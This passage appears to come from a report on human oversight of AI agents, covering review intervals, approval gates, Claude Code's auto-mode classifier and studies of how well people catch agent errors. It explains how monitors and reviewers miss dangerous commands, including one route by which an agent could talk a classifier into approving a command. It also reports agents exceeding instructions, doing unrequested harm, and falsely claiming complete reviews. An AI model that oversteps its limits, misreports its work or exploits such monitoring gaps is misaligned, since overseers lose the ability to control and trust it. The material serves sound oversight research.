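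If errors arrive at a constant rate *r*, an agent completes a task of *t* hours with probability e^(−rt). The horizon is the task length at which that probability is one half, so r = ln 2 / horizon ≈ 0.69 / horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The table uses horizons of one hour and 27 hours and assumes that a check takes 15 minutes.

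| | One-hour horizon | 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per hour of work | 0.69 | 0.026 |
| Work between checks, by the square-root rule | 36 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| Work between checks, by the exact formula | 29 minutes | 3.0 hours |
| Chance of an error in the square-root interval | 34% | 8% |
| Time added by checks and repeated work | 115% | 17% |

The approximation is less accurate in the one-hour column. It assumes that errors are rare and that repeated work doesn't fail again, but here a third of the intervals contain an error. The rule gives an overhead of 83%, while the true figure under the same assumptions is 115%. Even so, using the rule's interval of 36 minutes instead of the optimal 29 adds only about 1% to the total time. A bigger concern is that supervision more than doubles the time the work takes, so a team might do better to give such an agent shorter tasks or do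 the work itself.

These intervals are in hours of human work. An agent might finish a 3.1-hour interval in a few minutes, so a person would have to check its work that often. The rule also counts repeated work at the cost of having a person do it. If rerunning the agent costs only a tenth as much, the overhead becomes C/T + 0.1rT, and the interval for the 27-hour horizon rises from 3.1 to 9.9 hours. Lower rerun costs are a good reason to stop less often, provided that the errors do no harm outside the pipeline.

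The best interval also depends on how long each review takes. Suppose a reviewer needs 5 minutes to get into the work plus 10 minutes for each hour of work reviewed, instead of a flat 15 minutes. The best interval at the 27-hour horizon then falls to about 1.7 hours. Each review takes about 22 minutes, but most of that is reading, and reviewing less often would not reduce the total reading time.

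A constant error rate is a convenient assumption but probably wrong. Ord had earlier proposed it as a starting point, but gave it up in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a curve that allowed the failure rate to rise or fall during a task, and the rate fell for every model. An agent with a given 50% horizon therefore does worse on short tasks than a constant rate implies. On the fitted curve, an agent with a 27-hour horizon fails about 17% of 3.1-hour tasks, compared with 8% at a constant rate. If the agent treats the work after each check as a fresh task, the best interval between checks drops to about 2.5 hours. If the rate keeps falling through the whole run, the first checks should be closer together than the later ones.

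That correction is uncertain. Another curve fits METR's data slightly better, and Ord points out that the two curves give very different success rates for very short tasks. At 99% reliability, the horizon is twenty times as long under one curve as under the other.

The horizons may also be off. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human completion times behind them. A systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The best interval would change less, because it depends on the square root of the horizon. If the true horizon were anywhere between 12 and 62 hours, the best interval would be between 2.1 and 4.7 hours, and using 3.1 hours would add at most about 9% to the overhead.

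A much larger discrepancy would matter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's published figures on its internal work, and puts the extrapolated horizons at 33 times the internal ones at 80% reliability. Dividing the 27-hour horizon by 33 would shorten the interval from 3.1 hours to about 33 minutes. The comparison involves different tasks and a different level of reliability, so it is a reason for caution about benchmarks, but the factor of 33 should not be applied as a correction. The two horizons in the table also come from different sets of tasks, so their ratio does not measure progress.

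A team's own records are a better source of *r* than any benchmark. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a benchmark figure and updating it as results come in. A team might begin as if it had already seen 9 correct steps and 1 wrong one, for a success rate of 90%. If 38 of the next 40 steps are correct, the estimate becomes 47 out of 50, or 94%. The larger the imaginary starting sample, the more slowly real results change the estimate. The records include only the errors that someone finds, so a careless reviewer makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

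### Deciding on a single gate

Some decisions are about whether to have a gate at all, such as whether an editor should read every article before publication. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave an *all-or-none rule* for the same decision in factories, where a manager can inspect incoming parts before assembly. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, k₂ the cost of letting a faulty one through, and *p* the share of parts that are faulty. The manager should inspect every part if

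p > k₁ / k₂

and none if *p* is lower.

Inspecting only some of the parts is never cheaper than inspecting all or none. If the manager inspects a share *s* of them, the average cost per part is s·k₁ + (1 − s)·p·k₂. This is a straight line in *s*, so its lowest point is at 0 or 1. This reasoning applies when nobody can tell in advance which parts are riskier, but an editor often can tell which articles are. If a review costs $20 and a published error costs $2,000, a review is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 1%. The editor should then review every court report if 4% of them contain errors, and no recipes if 0.2% of them do.

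Deming's rule also assumes that inspection finds every fault. If a reviewer has a detection rate of *d*, a review prevents an expected loss of d·p·k₂, and it is worth having if

p > k₁ / (d·k₂).

If a review again costs $20 and a missed error costs $2,000, a reviewer who catches every error is worth paying when more than 1% of articles contain one. For a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, a measured rate discussed in the next section, the threshold rises to 7.4%. If 5% of articles contain an error, the perfect reviewer prevents $100 of expected loss per article, while the weaker one prevents $13.60, which is less than the review costs.

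A weak reviewer therefore strengthens the case for removing a gate when errors cost little, but improving the review makes more sense when they cost a lot. Suppose 10% of products contain an error. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors leaves 8.6% of products faulty, which is still above the threshold, so a second review is worth its cost, and a third is narrowly worth it too. Three reviews cost $60 and leave about 6.5% of products faulty, even if each reviewer misses different errors, whereas a single reviewer who caught 80% of errors would leave 2%.

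The rule also needs adjusting when repairs are expensive. If fixing an error at the gate costs $500, catching it saves only $1,500 of the $2,000, so the threshold rises to 1.3% for a perfect reviewer and 9.8% for the weaker one. Repairs can be expensive at a gate placed at the end of a long experiment, because they may include rerunning the experiment.

### Why averages mislead before an irreversible step

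Averaging the expected loss across actions can hide one action where an error would be very costly. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong. For 999 of them, an error costs $10 to repair. The remaining action deletes old customer records, and deleting the wrong ones would cost $1 million. The average expected loss is about $5 per action, so someone who applied Deming's rule to the average would not pay $20 to review any of them. But the expected loss from the deletion alone is $5,000. The sensible plan is to require human approval only before the deletion.

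Checking at regular intervals has a similar weakness. With a 27-hour horizon and a check every 3.1 hours, there is about an 8% chance that an irreversible step just before the next check follows an error made since the last one. The gate therefore belongs immediately before the step, even if the last scheduled check was recent. Zhou and colleagues, whose model is based only on time, suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future versions, however accurate the agent seems.

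Aupy and colleagues show that minimising only average waste can greatly increase the risk of losing all progress. They modelled a ten-day computation that kept its last three saved states and detected errors only after a delay. When each save took 10 minutes, saving about every 100 minutes minimised average waste. There was then a 1 in 2,617 chance that an error would go undetected until no good saved state remained, forcing the computation to start again. When each save took one minute, the best interval fell below 35 minutes and average waste fell from 23% to under 10%, but the chance of having to start again rose to one half. Saving more often meant that the program could replace all its good saved states before it detected an error.

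Lengthening the interval to about 111 minutes reduced that risk to 1 in 10,000, with 15% waste. Aupy and colleagues therefore set a limit on the risk first and then minimised the waste within it. The same order suits an agent pipeline, where teams can first place gates before irreversible steps and then use the square-root rule for the work between them. Teams that rely on rollback should also keep old versions for longer than errors usually take to surface.

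Expected cost has two further weaknesses when the loss is large. It doesn't reflect whether the owner can bear the loss. A 0.5% chance of disaster per run becomes a 63% chance of at least one over 200 runs, and a small company may not survive the first. The probability of disaster is also hard to measure. Even if 1% of runs ended in disaster, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 runs, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of safety.

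A gate also doesn't remove most of the risk if the reviewer is poor. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the $20 review before the deletion is still well worth its cost because it prevents $680 of expected loss, but another $4,320 remains. Making a backup first, or withholding permission to delete, would protect the records from errors the reviewer misses.

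## Approving plans and approving single actions

Before an agent acts, it may have to wait for a person to approve its plan or a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the company's coding agent proposes, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

That gap suggests that people think harder about plans. It doesn't show that they find more errors, because someone can reject a sound plan over taste or approve a dangerous command without reading it. Experiments with known errors are more informative, and their results are discouraging for both kinds of approval.

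### What a plan has to contain

An approver can judge only what is in the plan, and "update the customer database and check that it works" gives them nothing specific to object to. A useful plan includes its scope, the permissions the agent needs, a budget, and the *acceptance criteria*, which are the results that would count as success. The table gives hypothetical wording for these items, using the database change from the mapping example, where a developer wanted to allow empty values in one column and the agent planned a full migration.

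| | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Update the customer database | Allow empty values in the phone column, and change no other column |
| Permissions | Use whatever tools are needed | Edit the change script and run it on a test copy; ask before touching the live database |
| Budget | Finish quickly | Stop and report after one hour or $20 |
| Acceptance criteria | Make sure it works | A customer without a phone number saves correctly, existing tests pass, and the number of records stays the same |

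The scope lets the approver compare the plan with the original request and notice if the change has grown. The permissions show which irreversible steps are coming, and so where to require approval for a single action. The budget limits the team's loss to at most an hour and $20 if the plan turns out to be wrong. The acceptance criteria matter most at the end of the run, because the reviewer can then check the result against a standard set in advance.

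A plan should also list the agent's assumptions, such as which quarters a quarterly table covers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions for people checking finished answers. The 12 participants found errors faster, but they were no more accurate overall and were more confident when they missed an error. Listing assumptions probably saves approvers time but doesn't make them more careful.

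### How Magentic-UI agrees a plan with the user

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft Research prototype whose agents browse the web, write code and handle files. Its form of plan approval is *co-planning*, in which the person can edit the plan as well as accept it:

1. The lead agent decides whether the request is clear and, if it isn't, asks a question.
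2. It writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language and assigns each step to an agent.
3. The person edits the steps directly, describes a change in a message, or asks for a new plan. This continues until they accept one.
4. During the run, the lead agent keeps comparing progress with the plan. If the plan no longer works, it writes another and asks for approval again.

The fourth step only partly deals with plans that change after approval. The lead agent decides when a new plan is needed, so the person may never see a change of method within a step.

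Writing plans in plain language involves a similar compromise. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing them as computer programs, which can express more complicated procedures but are harder for users to understand. Plain sentences are easy to read and edit, but they leave the agent more room for interpretation.

Co-planning is most useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to search Amazon. The request is clear and the plan is reasonable, but the user may know that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger.

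Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. Seven edited plans before the run, usually to add personal preferences, which supports the view that many plan rejections are a matter of taste. Ten changed something after the agent had started, with varying success. People often discover what they want only when they see results, so they may still want changes after approving a plan carefully. Five complained that plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step. One participant admitted to being "quite lenient on the plans" because the system was unfamiliar.

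A larger test used an AI model as a stand-in for the user. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the agents succeeded 30.3% of the time alone and 51.9% of the time with a stand-in that had a human-written plan for each question. The stand-in also helped during the run and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the improvement can't be attributed to co-planning alone. The result does suggest that an approver's knowledge of the task helps a lot.

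### Why people approve flawed plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested how people judge plans when some contain errors. They recruited 347 people online to supervise an agent on six simulated tasks, such as repaying a credit card or booking a flight, and analysed the results of the 248 who remained after exclusions, mainly for failed attention checks. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. One group of participants could edit the plans, a second could correct individual actions during the run, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither.

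Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. In the two groups that could not edit plans, between 3% and 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and the group. The clearest case was a request for two currency transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. None of the 127 people in those two groups got a correct result, yet between 80% and 89% trusted the plan. Editing helped a little, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan ended with both transactions done, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action rule.

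He and colleagues suggest that users trusted the plans because they looked competent. The plans had numbered steps and a clear structure, and they covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." A person reading such a plan can confirm that every step makes sense, but nothing on the page shows them that a step is missing. Only someone who remembered how the agent turned steps into actions could see the currency flaw. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw something similar with finished work, where people accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed "reasonable".

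The explanation is believable, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Nobody saw the same flaw in a badly written plan, so we can't tell how much of the trust came from the presentation.

The way the researchers scored trust is a bigger problem. They asked whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but marked the answers against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan was flawed, yet the agent still reached the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was often sensible. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only 6% of fully automatic runs succeeded. The currency task is therefore much better evidence of unearned trust than the average across all six tasks.

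Editing also made good plans worse. On the researchers' five-point scale, the three correct plans fell from 5.0 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them, while the flawed currency plan rose from 2.0 to about 2.3. In the simplest task, setting an alarm, about 92% of people got the right result with the original plan and about 78% when they could edit it. People who could edit also found planning more mentally demanding and more frustrating. An approval screen should allow edits but not prompt for them, and an approver who cannot name a specific fault should probably leave the plan alone.

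Even when the agent started from a fully correct plan, it reached a wrong result in 235 of 717 cases (33%). Letting people correct individual actions raised success on the Japan trip from 6% to 23%, although this was the only task where it made a statistically significant difference. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, and current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes. But people may not have become better at noticing what a plan leaves out, and newer models write more convincing plans.

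### What a plan approval switches on

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and runs commands to explore the project, then proposes a plan. In most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the person approves the plan. Anthropic's documentation lists three main responses: approve the plan and let the agent proceed in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning. The person can also edit the plan in a text editor first.

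Users normally ask for improvements to a plan by choosing "keep planning", which may help explain why they reject so many plans. Refusing a command, by contrast, usually interrupts work already under way.

The menu also combines approving the plan with choosing the mode it runs in. A person who thinks the plan is good may approve it in auto mode without considering whether a later step needs its own approval. There is also a small risk of approving the plan by accident, because the key combination that switches modes elsewhere in the program accepts the plan at this prompt. If the work includes irreversible steps, the team should decide how to approve those steps before anyone reaches the menu.

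### How many dangerous commands people catch

Magentic-UI prompts users to approve only some actions. Its developers label each type of action in advance. Scrolling never needs approval, uploading a file always does, and an AI model judges uncertain cases such as clicking a button. The 12 participants still disagreed about the right number of prompts. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while four specifically wanted a prompt before a payment. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan just after requesting the change themselves.

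Claude Code's manual mode asks much more often, before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. It attributes the high approval rate partly to *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention from approving repeated requests. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

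A high approval rate proves little by itself, because if one request in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.5% of all requests. The important measure is the detection rate, the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer catches. Anthropic measured it by planting dangerous requests.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89%.

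Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Neither the classifier nor the testers caught 110 of the commands, about one in ten. If the testers had checked everything the classifier allowed, the number caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. Having an inattentive person review what an automated check allows therefore adds almost no safety, even though it looks like a second safeguard.

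Testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If people who click quickly also see more prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

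Fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even when fresh. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their daily work. They also had little reason to worry, because the code wasn't theirs and an error wouldn't affect them. A developer working on their own company's database would probably catch more. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to see, such as an ordinary deletion aimed at the wrong folder.

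Even a gate that catches few errors can be worth a few seconds of a developer's time. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds at $60 an hour, or about 17 cents, and an error costs $2,000. With a detection rate of 13.6%, the formula for a single gate makes the prompt worthwhile if more than one such action in about 1,600 is wrong. With a detection rate of 5%, the threshold is one in 600. The error rate for reading a file or running a routine test may well be below both thresholds. The calculation also ignores each prompt's effect on later prompts, so it makes routine prompts look more worthwhile than they are.

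### How the classifier routes an action

Anthropic's response was to hand most action approvals to the classifier, in a setting called auto mode. This became the starting mode for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and has since become the starting mode on every plan. Manual mode remains available, and organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, together with the current documentation, explains how an action passes through the system:

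1. The user's rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action and an ask rule sends it to a person. An allow rule lets it through, unless the rule is so broad that it would permit almost any code to run.
2. Tools that only read information go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project, because version control lets the user review them and restore the earlier text.
3. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It first gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it takes a second, slower look and reasons about the case before deciding.
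4. If the answer is still no, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the program ends the run.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent could get a bad command approved by claiming that the user had already agreed.

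The second look makes the system usable by clearing most of the harmless actions that the quick check would block. In 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' normal work, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the full process also missed more errors, letting through 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, compared with 6.6% for the quick check. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

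In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a *pull request*, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A plan that states permissions explicitly can strengthen action approval, because it leaves the classifier less to infer. Important limits are safer in the user's own messages, since the classifier may not see limits that appear only in the agent's text.

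### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, but those teams chose to adopt it and may differ in other ways. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance, but its size depends on which commands the researchers chose and how seriously the testers took the work.

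The tester study also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the 89% means little without the share of harmless actions the classifier blocks. The 0.4% figure suggests that this share is low, but it comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic also cites the roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, that include a refusal as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that rate. If each session has 25 harmless actions and the classifier blocks 0.4% of such actions, about 10% of sessions will include a refusal.

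Evidence from real use agrees with the tester study but is weaker. Anthropic used an AI model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work. Looking only at flagged sessions could also distort the result. If auto mode triggers more flags for trivial reasons, a smaller share of its flagged sessions will contain harm even if the number of harmful actions stays the same.

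Software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But Willison points out that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Unlike either kind of approval, this still works when the reviewer and the classifier make the same mistake, as they did for 110 of the 1,053 commands.

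### Experienced users watch and interrupt

People who use an agent a lot tend to move away from approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

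Anthropic sees this as a change of method, in which new users approve actions in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but some rise in interruptions would be expected anyway, because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing and has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have worked differently from the start.

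An interruption does not always mean that the user caught an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures show that experienced users are still paying some attention, but they don't measure how many errors those users miss.

Even an experienced person who is monitoring the work can't always intervene in time. They can interrupt a long edit halfway through, but a command that deletes a database may finish before they have read it. Monitoring can therefore replace approval for reversible work, but irreversible steps still need prior approval or restricted access.

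The agent can also stop itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of the time to get approval before acting. Auto mode weakens this safeguard because it encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Teams that use auto mode have more reason to settle the goal and assumptions in a plan first.

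### Which actions to keep for a person

Anthropic argues against requiring human approval for every action because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. But it advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). When it introduced auto mode, it acknowledged that someone who already reviewed every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode's classifier.

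This advice is consistent with the study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, because the study measured how people respond to one prompt in a stream of routine ones. An engineer who spends ten minutes examining a single database change, with the plan and test results at hand, is doing a quite different task. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for that kind of review, so the case for it depends on the size of the possible loss and the small number of reviews involved.

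The number of approvals can be small. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is rough because an AI model made the judgements from limited context. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed approval, a run of 1,000 actions would need about eight approvals, far fewer than the 50 after which the testers caught almost nothing.

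Claude Code's ask rules make this arrangement possible because they prompt the person even in auto mode. For the database change, the developer could approve the plan, let the agent edit and test on a copy in auto mode, and set an ask rule for any command that touches the live database. The prompt should show the exact command, the database it will affect and the time of the last backup, so the developer can check them against the plan before agreeing.

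## Reviewing finished work

A person who approves only the plan and a few irreversible actions first sees most of the agent's work when the run ends. They get a polished result and a long record of how the agent produced it, and must either approve the result or discard some of the work behind it.

Most of the record of an agent's steps doesn't help a reviewer check the result. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs in which agents looked things up or completed tasks on websites. The average run had 12 steps, but only three mattered for checking the answer. The others were page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

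### How well people check an agent's answers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with co-planning.

In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and had the standard record, which lists every action with summaries and screenshots. The person and agent together got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten, and a price comparison wrong in ten of twelve. The price task asked how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one, and only three of the six people noticed. The aquarium has separate prices for Washington State residents, but the agent assumed that the family lived out of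 state, and two people noticed. Neither mistake made the final figure look odd, and many participants opened the record only when something in the answer seemed unlikely.

The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linking each claim to a screenshot, and a *specification* listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart (39%), 12 of 23 with the linked text (52%) and 15 of 23 with the specification (65%). But each display came with its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the specification's errors may have been easier to spot. People also spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the specification, compared with five with the linked text. Eight of the 12 people had already taken part in the first study.

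For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked a specification to the full record and tested it with 12 new people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the standard record for four and the new display for the other four. The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

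| | Standard record | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when they rightly accepted an answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

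Accuracy rose from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from no longer rejecting good answers. The time saving is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero. Over all answers, it was only 12 seconds.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard record, people felt less sure when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new display, they were about equally sure in both cases. This finding rests on only 11 missed errors per display, but it has a plausible cause. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, following the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, which made the false claim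 more convincing.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design. Their system reopens the web pages behind an answer with the agent's searches and filters still in place. In a test with 14 people, correct reviews took 130 seconds on average, compared with 168 for an ordinary display with source links. Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. People corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with the new system and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

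Better displays have so far saved reviewers time but haven't clearly helped them catch more errors. A real improvement could have been missed, because even a rise in the detection rate from 54% to 75% would probably not show up in a study with 24 wrong answers per display.

### Checks that cannot reveal the error

A larger experiment on code helps explain why people miss errors even when they try to check. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence of the limits of human oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a *silent defect* in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered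 only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each review got:

| How the review ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
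| Extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Extra checks concerned a different risk | 5 |
| A check exposed the defect, but the person misread the result | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The person fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose it. In 34 of the 43 failures, the person never produced a result that revealed the error, so reading their results more carefully would not have helped.

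Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests choosing a reviewer who could have done the work, even if someone else knows the agent better.

Feedback may also help. After the first three tasks, people saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before but targeted them better. Practice could explain part of the rise, and any added alertness may not last. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and that second group included just six people.

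The 39% catch rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since it ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. One participant admitted checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes. On the other hand, two-thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty, which gave people more reason for suspicion than most reviewers have. If 10% of a pipeline's products contained an error and its reviewer caught 39% of those errors, 6.1% of the released products would still be faulty.

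### Whether output review can be enough

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone. It concludes that people must assess the work while the agent is running, because agents can also take damaging or irreversible actions and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. It adds that people who oversee agents instead of doing a task themselves gradually lose the ability to judge that work.

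The position paper is right about irreversible actions, since a review at the end comes too late to prevent them. But its claim about output is too general. The paper reports no new experiment, and the three sources it cites for the claim include a 2021 experiment on decision aids and a 2020 blog post about AI systems that exploit loopholes in their goals. Neither of these two measures how many errors people find in an agent's finished work.

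Some outputs are easy to check however the agent produced them. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms. The reviewer can therefore skip the proof and the agent's record, but still has to read the theorem. Suppose an agent proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that theorem, because the theorem doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Reading the theorem, its definitions and its axioms still takes far less work than reading a long proof.

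A passing test is weaker evidence because it covers only the cases someone chose. Every silent defect in the coding experiment passed the automatic checks, but one more test, with a charge and an equal refund, would have exposed the billing defect. One of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) wanted people to take full responsibility for the tests and treat the code as "a complete black box". The safety of that approach would depend on how complete the tests are. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can also build the same misunderstanding into both.

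Claims of completeness are among the hardest to check. To confirm that an agent found every tuna recipe on a website, a reviewer has to search the site again. The agent's own account is poor evidence. In a 2026 study by Smyth and colleagues, reported by Wang and colleagues, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose that they had skipped files.

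A run can also do harm even when its output is correct. The agent that renamed its own account after a colleague might have gone on to deliver a working server, and inspecting the server would not have revealed the change. Output review alone is therefore enough only when the run has no harmful effects outside the pipeline and the team has a reliable test of success. For most research papers and articles, the team has no such test.

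Even then, there are other options besides watching the agent throughout the run. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did so, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves say that agents produce information faster than people can follow it. Their proposed remedies include *batch review*, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together, so people still review finished work but in smaller portions.

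### The pressure to approve

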